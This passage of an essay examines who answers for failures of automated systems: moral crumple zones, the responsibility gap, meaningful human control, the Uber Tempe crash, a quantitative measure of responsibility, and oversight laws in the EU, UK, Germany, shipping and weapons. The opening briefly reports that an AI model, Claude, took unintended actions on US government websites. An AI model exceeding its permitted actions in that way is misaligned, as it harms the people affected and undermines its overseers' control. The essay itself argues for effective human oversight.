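These recommendations were not law. Newsom wanted action on the bills within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 7 December, legislators introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*).

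In response to Anthropic's October report, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Better security makes an incident less likely, but it doesn't settle who may order a system stopped once an incident has begun. Newsom's office called Washington's approach to AI safety mostly voluntary and offered California's mandatory rules as the alternative.

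A state shutdown would be a very large-scale case of what the last row of the table describes. It would halt every agent running on the model mid-task, including agents at hospitals and shops that had nothing to do with the emergency. Those organisations would need a fallback for a stop they neither ordered nor expected.

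## Who answers for the outcome, and what the law requires

Suppose the state orders a shutdown, a hospital's AI system stops in the middle of a shift, and a patient dies. People will ask who should have prevented it. A chain of command makes that easy to answer because it lists a person for every job. A serious objection to such chains is that a company can name an operator, give that person very little power over the system, and blame them after an accident, which makes no one safer.

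Longo warns of the opposite danger, that the operator nearest the system tends to get the blame if an organisation doesn't spell out who is accountable for what. Both concerns can be right, because that operator is open to blame if there is no chain and also if the chain lists only front-line staff. A chain protects the operator better if it also names whoever chose the equipment, the staffing and the limits.

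### Blaming the nearest operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the usual name for situations in which a human operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure despite having had limited control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology instead of the operator.

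Elish argues that the way organisations set up the operator's job makes the operator likely to be blamed, which goes beyond scapegoating. An autopilot, for example, meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. On Air France 447 the autopilot disconnected as designed, so by that standard only the crew could have failed. American headlines focused on the pilots, although BEA had also pointed to training and cockpit feedback. Airbus already knew that the speed sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

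Her other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for an important cooling-water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later a front-page headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The operators did make the mistake, but they had authority over the pumps without the information they needed to use it correctly.

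Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't see the fault, and that the public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. People may therefore be most likely to blame operators when an accident becomes famous at once and the operator had a visible chance to prevent it. A few well-known accidents can't show how common this is, and Elish writes about public perceptions in the United States, not legal liability.

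### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the owner through a manual that describes what the machine will do. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the curtains, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

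A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and neither could the building's owner. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable, so the mistake isn't evidence of poor work. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

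Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. This seems more important than he allows. A manufacturer can usually predict that there will be mistakes, even if it can't predict each one, and can limit the damage, for instance with a fixed rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. The refund shop could do the same with its hourly limit, without knowing how its agent would go wrong.

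*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. One reason to agree with the second point is that compensation doesn't require blame, since, as Matthias himself observes, insurance and taxes already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But a family that has lost someone may also want an explanation and someone with a duty to prevent the next death. If nobody has that duty, the operator is the easiest person to blame, which is how Elish thinks a responsibility gap can turn into a moral crumple zone.

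### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted to rule out arrangements in which a person merely presses a button whenever a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turn the phrase into two conditions that a system must meet.

Under the *tracking* condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them. One example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The chlorine software fails in a similar way. People want it to respond to the chlorine in the water, but it responds to a sensor, and once the sensor drifts, its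 reading no longer matches the chlorine level.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. An organisation can fail this test without anyone behaving badly. In one example, no one meets both requirements because the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

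People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, a pilot has a duty to check before a flight that the equipment will let them do what they may need to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check feasible. The process engineer should therefore test whether she can reach the pump from home before she agrees to be the deputy for chlorine dosing. If she can't, the company should fix the connection or choose someone else.

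This partly answers Matthias, because nobody needs to predict every action of a learning machine. Someone only has to understand how the machine can fail and accept responsibility for using it anyway. It answers the objection about blame less well. Since one person can satisfy the tracing condition, a company could train its most junior operator well and leave everyone else out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that reading. They want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and they regard finding someone to blame afterwards as only a small part of tracing. But their conditions don't specify how many people that takes or how senior they should be.

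### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and relied on Vasquez to act.

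Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The case against Vasquez is substantial. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It ruled out fatigue, drugs and a lack of knowledge of the system. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking through the windscreen, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to understand their plant with a gauge missing.

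Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras, which would have let managers see who was using a phone.

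The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. It called prolonged distraction a typical effect of relying on automation. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with impaired judgement.

A driver with 1.2 seconds left to act has almost no chance unless they have already seen the danger. Even in experiments, people take an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to a takeover request. Once the software had failed to recognise Herzberg, the design depended on one person who had been watching the car drive itself for 19 minutes. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. It also put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring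 drivers' attention in real time and re-enabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber could have taken at least these three steps before the crash.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported.

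The Uber case supports Elish's argument, though not completely. It had the two features she associates with moral crumple zones: immediate publicity and a visible operator. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver, Vasquez. But Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests, since she could have braked if she had been watching. Blaming her is reasonable, but it is harder to defend a result in which the only criminal conviction went to the person with the least say over the braking software, the number of staff and the supervision of drivers.

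Part of the explanation may be that a prosecutor can show a jury a video of someone looking down. Company decisions involve many people over many months, and each decision may have seemed defensible at the time. The NTSB did examine those decisions, but it investigates causes and does not assign blame. US law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Matthias's responsibility gap barely applied to the Tempe crash. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would misclassify that pedestrian, but everyone had reason to expect a system under development to make mistakes. The chain of command for a test car could therefore have started months before the drive, by naming who could switch off a safety system or remove the second driver, and who had to agree. Watching the road would still have been Vasquez's job, but someone else would have had to answer for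 what happened if she didn't do it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recommend something similar for AI in general, including traceable responsibilities and senior posts dedicated to safety. They think many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers and users. They also warn that accidents can happen when every part works as specified. A chain that only assigns one person to each part would not cover such an accident, so someone also needs to be responsible for how the parts work together.

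### Measuring a person's share

It would help to know in advance whether an operator has any real influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that runs from 0 to 1. It takes the uncertainty left in the outcome once we know the machine's output, and divides it by the total uncertainty in the outcome:

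share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the machine's output. *H* is *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability *p*,

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*),

which gives 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose an alarm system tells an operator to stop a machine half the time and leave it running the other half. An operator who always follows this advice scores 0, because anyone who knows the advice also knows the outcome. If the operator does the opposite of the advice 10% of the time, the uncertainty about the outcome once the advice is known is about 0.47. The machine still stops half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 and the operator's share is 0.47. That seems high for someone who agrees with the alarm system nine times out of ten.

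The measure also doesn't distinguish correct reversals from incorrect ones. In the table, the alarm system is wrong 1% of the time, equally often in each direction.

| What the operator does | Share | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 | 1% |
| Reverses the advice only when it is wrong | 0.08 | 0% |
| Reverses 10% of the advice at random | 0.47 | 10.8% |
| Ignores the advice and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
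| Always does the opposite | 0 | 99% |

The perfect overseer in the second row scores far lower than the erratic one in the third. The operator in the last row scores 0, even though they ruin nearly every decision, because the outcome is still perfectly predictable from the alarm system's advice.

An operator who reverses decisions at random is causally responsible for the results, since they change a tenth of the outcomes. They are also accountable for those reversals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who knowingly settles an important matter with a coin toss can't blame the coin. But the operator is accountable for choosing to decide at random, which is nearly the opposite of meaningful control, because their reasons have no influence on which decisions they reverse. A company shouldn't be able to use random reversals by its staff as evidence of effective human oversight.

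Douer and Meyer largely avoid this problem when they apply the measure to weapons. They assume a rational operator who combines the machine's classification of a target with other evidence, so any disagreement with the machine reflects that evidence. Under these assumptions, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, and is close to 0 when the machine is three times as good.

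If time pressure is ignored, the share in this model depends on whether the operator has information that the machine lacks, not on whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop. That supports giving the grid supervisor a frequency meter that the AI system does not feed. It also supports the earlier doubt about adding signatures to an AI-generated intelligence report, because officers with no other evidence can contribute very little.

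The measure averages over many decisions and assumes that the person and the machine don't change over time, so it can't divide the blame for a single crash. A safety driver who almost never needs to intervene would have a tiny share of the causal responsibility over a year of driving, but that wouldn't excuse failing to brake for a pedestrian the one time it was necessary. Douer and Meyer distinguish this causal share from *role responsibility*, the duties a person is accountable for. A company could usefully compare the two before putting a system into use. If an operator has heavy duties and a causal share near 0, the company should find out whether the operator is rightly trusting an excellent machine or has no means of questioning it.

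### How the laws compare

Lawmakers have started to address this mismatch between duties and influence in quite different ways. The table shows whether each set of rules gives the people or companies with the main duty the power and information they need to meet it.

| Rules | Who has the main duty | Power to meet it | Information to meet it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI, usually companies | Yes | Mostly | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
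| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system | Yes | Yes | Passed, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| Germany's autonomous driving law | The vehicle's owner and a technical supervisor | Yes, within limits | Yes, if the vehicle reports the problem | In force since 2021 |
| International code for autonomous ships | The ship's master, who may be on land | Yes, while the link works | Depends on the link and sensors | Voluntary at first, mandatory version planned for 2032 |
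| US directive on autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators | Partly | Partly | Revised in 2023 |

### Tools and authority under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

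These articles come close to Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. They put the legal duty on companies and require them to equip the overseer. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, so it could cover the waterworks if the chlorine software counts as AI. A simple controller that follows fixed rules probably would not count.

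The EU has postponed the requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on its high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay gives companies time to find out whether their overseers could stop a system in practice.

In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) objects that nobody says who the overseer is, exactly how to meet the requirement or how to enforce it. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, because a company that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The other two are fairer, because the Act leaves the company to choose the overseer, and a regulator can check a training certificate more easily than an employee's freedom to say no. If managers judge staff by how many cases they clear in an hour, an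 overseer who stops to question the system will look slow, whatever authority the job description gives them.

The AI Act also does little to settle who compensates an injured person. A separate EU directive on defective products now expressly covers software. For products sold after 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must generally still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. This makes it less likely that an operator alone will pay for a design fault.

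### Drivers and supervisors in Britain and Germany

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driver's seat the clearest protection. While an authorised car is driving itself, that person is a *user-in-charge* and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The user still has duties that don't involve steering or braking, such as having insurance.

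The immunity ends when the user takes over, or when the time allowed after a takeover request runs out. To get authorisation, a company must show that its car gives the user a noticeable request and enough time to respond, and that the car can deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The latter requirement resembles the safe fallback in UN Regulation 157. But a few people will respond late however reasonable the time limit is, and they may become legally responsible again before they understand what is happening on the road.

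The Act would not have protected Vasquez. It covers users of cars that the authorities have approved as able to drive themselves, and she was supervising a prototype because it could not yet do so reliably. Safety drivers in tests can therefore still be prosecuted. The British government plans to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so owners of today's cars can't rely on the immunity either.

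Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its law requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it, early enough for the supervisor to respond. The vehicle must not carry out an instruction that would endanger people.

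The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, a task Bainbridge thought people could not do. If something goes wrong, the vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself. A 2022 ordinance set demanding technical qualifications for supervisors. The owner must arrange the supervision, is liable for damage even when not at fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

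Of these laws, Germany's matches the supervisor's duties most closely to what a person can do. Its weakness is that a vehicle may not recognise a fault. Uber's software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a remote supervisor would have had no request to answer. The law also sets no fixed number of vehicles per person, so a supervisor with too many could face a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco.

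### Masters of autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has kept the tradition of having one person in command. Under the principles it agreed for its code, every autonomous ship must have a human master, who may be on land if the technology allows it. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time. The master must always have the means to intervene. In principle, this would rule out the confusion on Air France 447 over which of two people was in charge.

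A master on land depends on a radio or satellite link both to control the ship and to get information about it. If a storm cuts the link, the master is still responsible for the ship but can neither see its surroundings nor steer it. The ship then needs a safe fallback that someone has approved in advance, and the master is mainly responsible for having checked that fallback before departure, much like the pilot in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example.

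Under the IMO's timetable, a voluntary code was due in 2026 and a mandatory version would take effect in January 2032, after a period for learning from experience. Until then, a shipping company's duties depend largely on the country whose flag the ship flies and on existing rules, most of which assume that the master is on board.

### Human judgement over weapons

US defence policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use. Douer and Meyer quote this wording from an earlier version, and the 2023 revision kept it. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. It does require realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand, including clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off.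 Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

These requirements give operators some of the power and information they need, but a judgement made while planning an attack may be out of date by the time the weapon selects its target. Some critics therefore want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that careful planning can be enough, because commanders would use a weapon only where they expect it to behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require a person to be close by at the moment of attack, but they doubt that today's commanders understand the weapons well enough.

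Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an AI-enabled weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general has the authority to launch the weapon but can't personally check most of these points. The engineers and testers who can check them would also need a place in the chain of command, with the authority to hold back a weapon whose limits they can't explain to the general.
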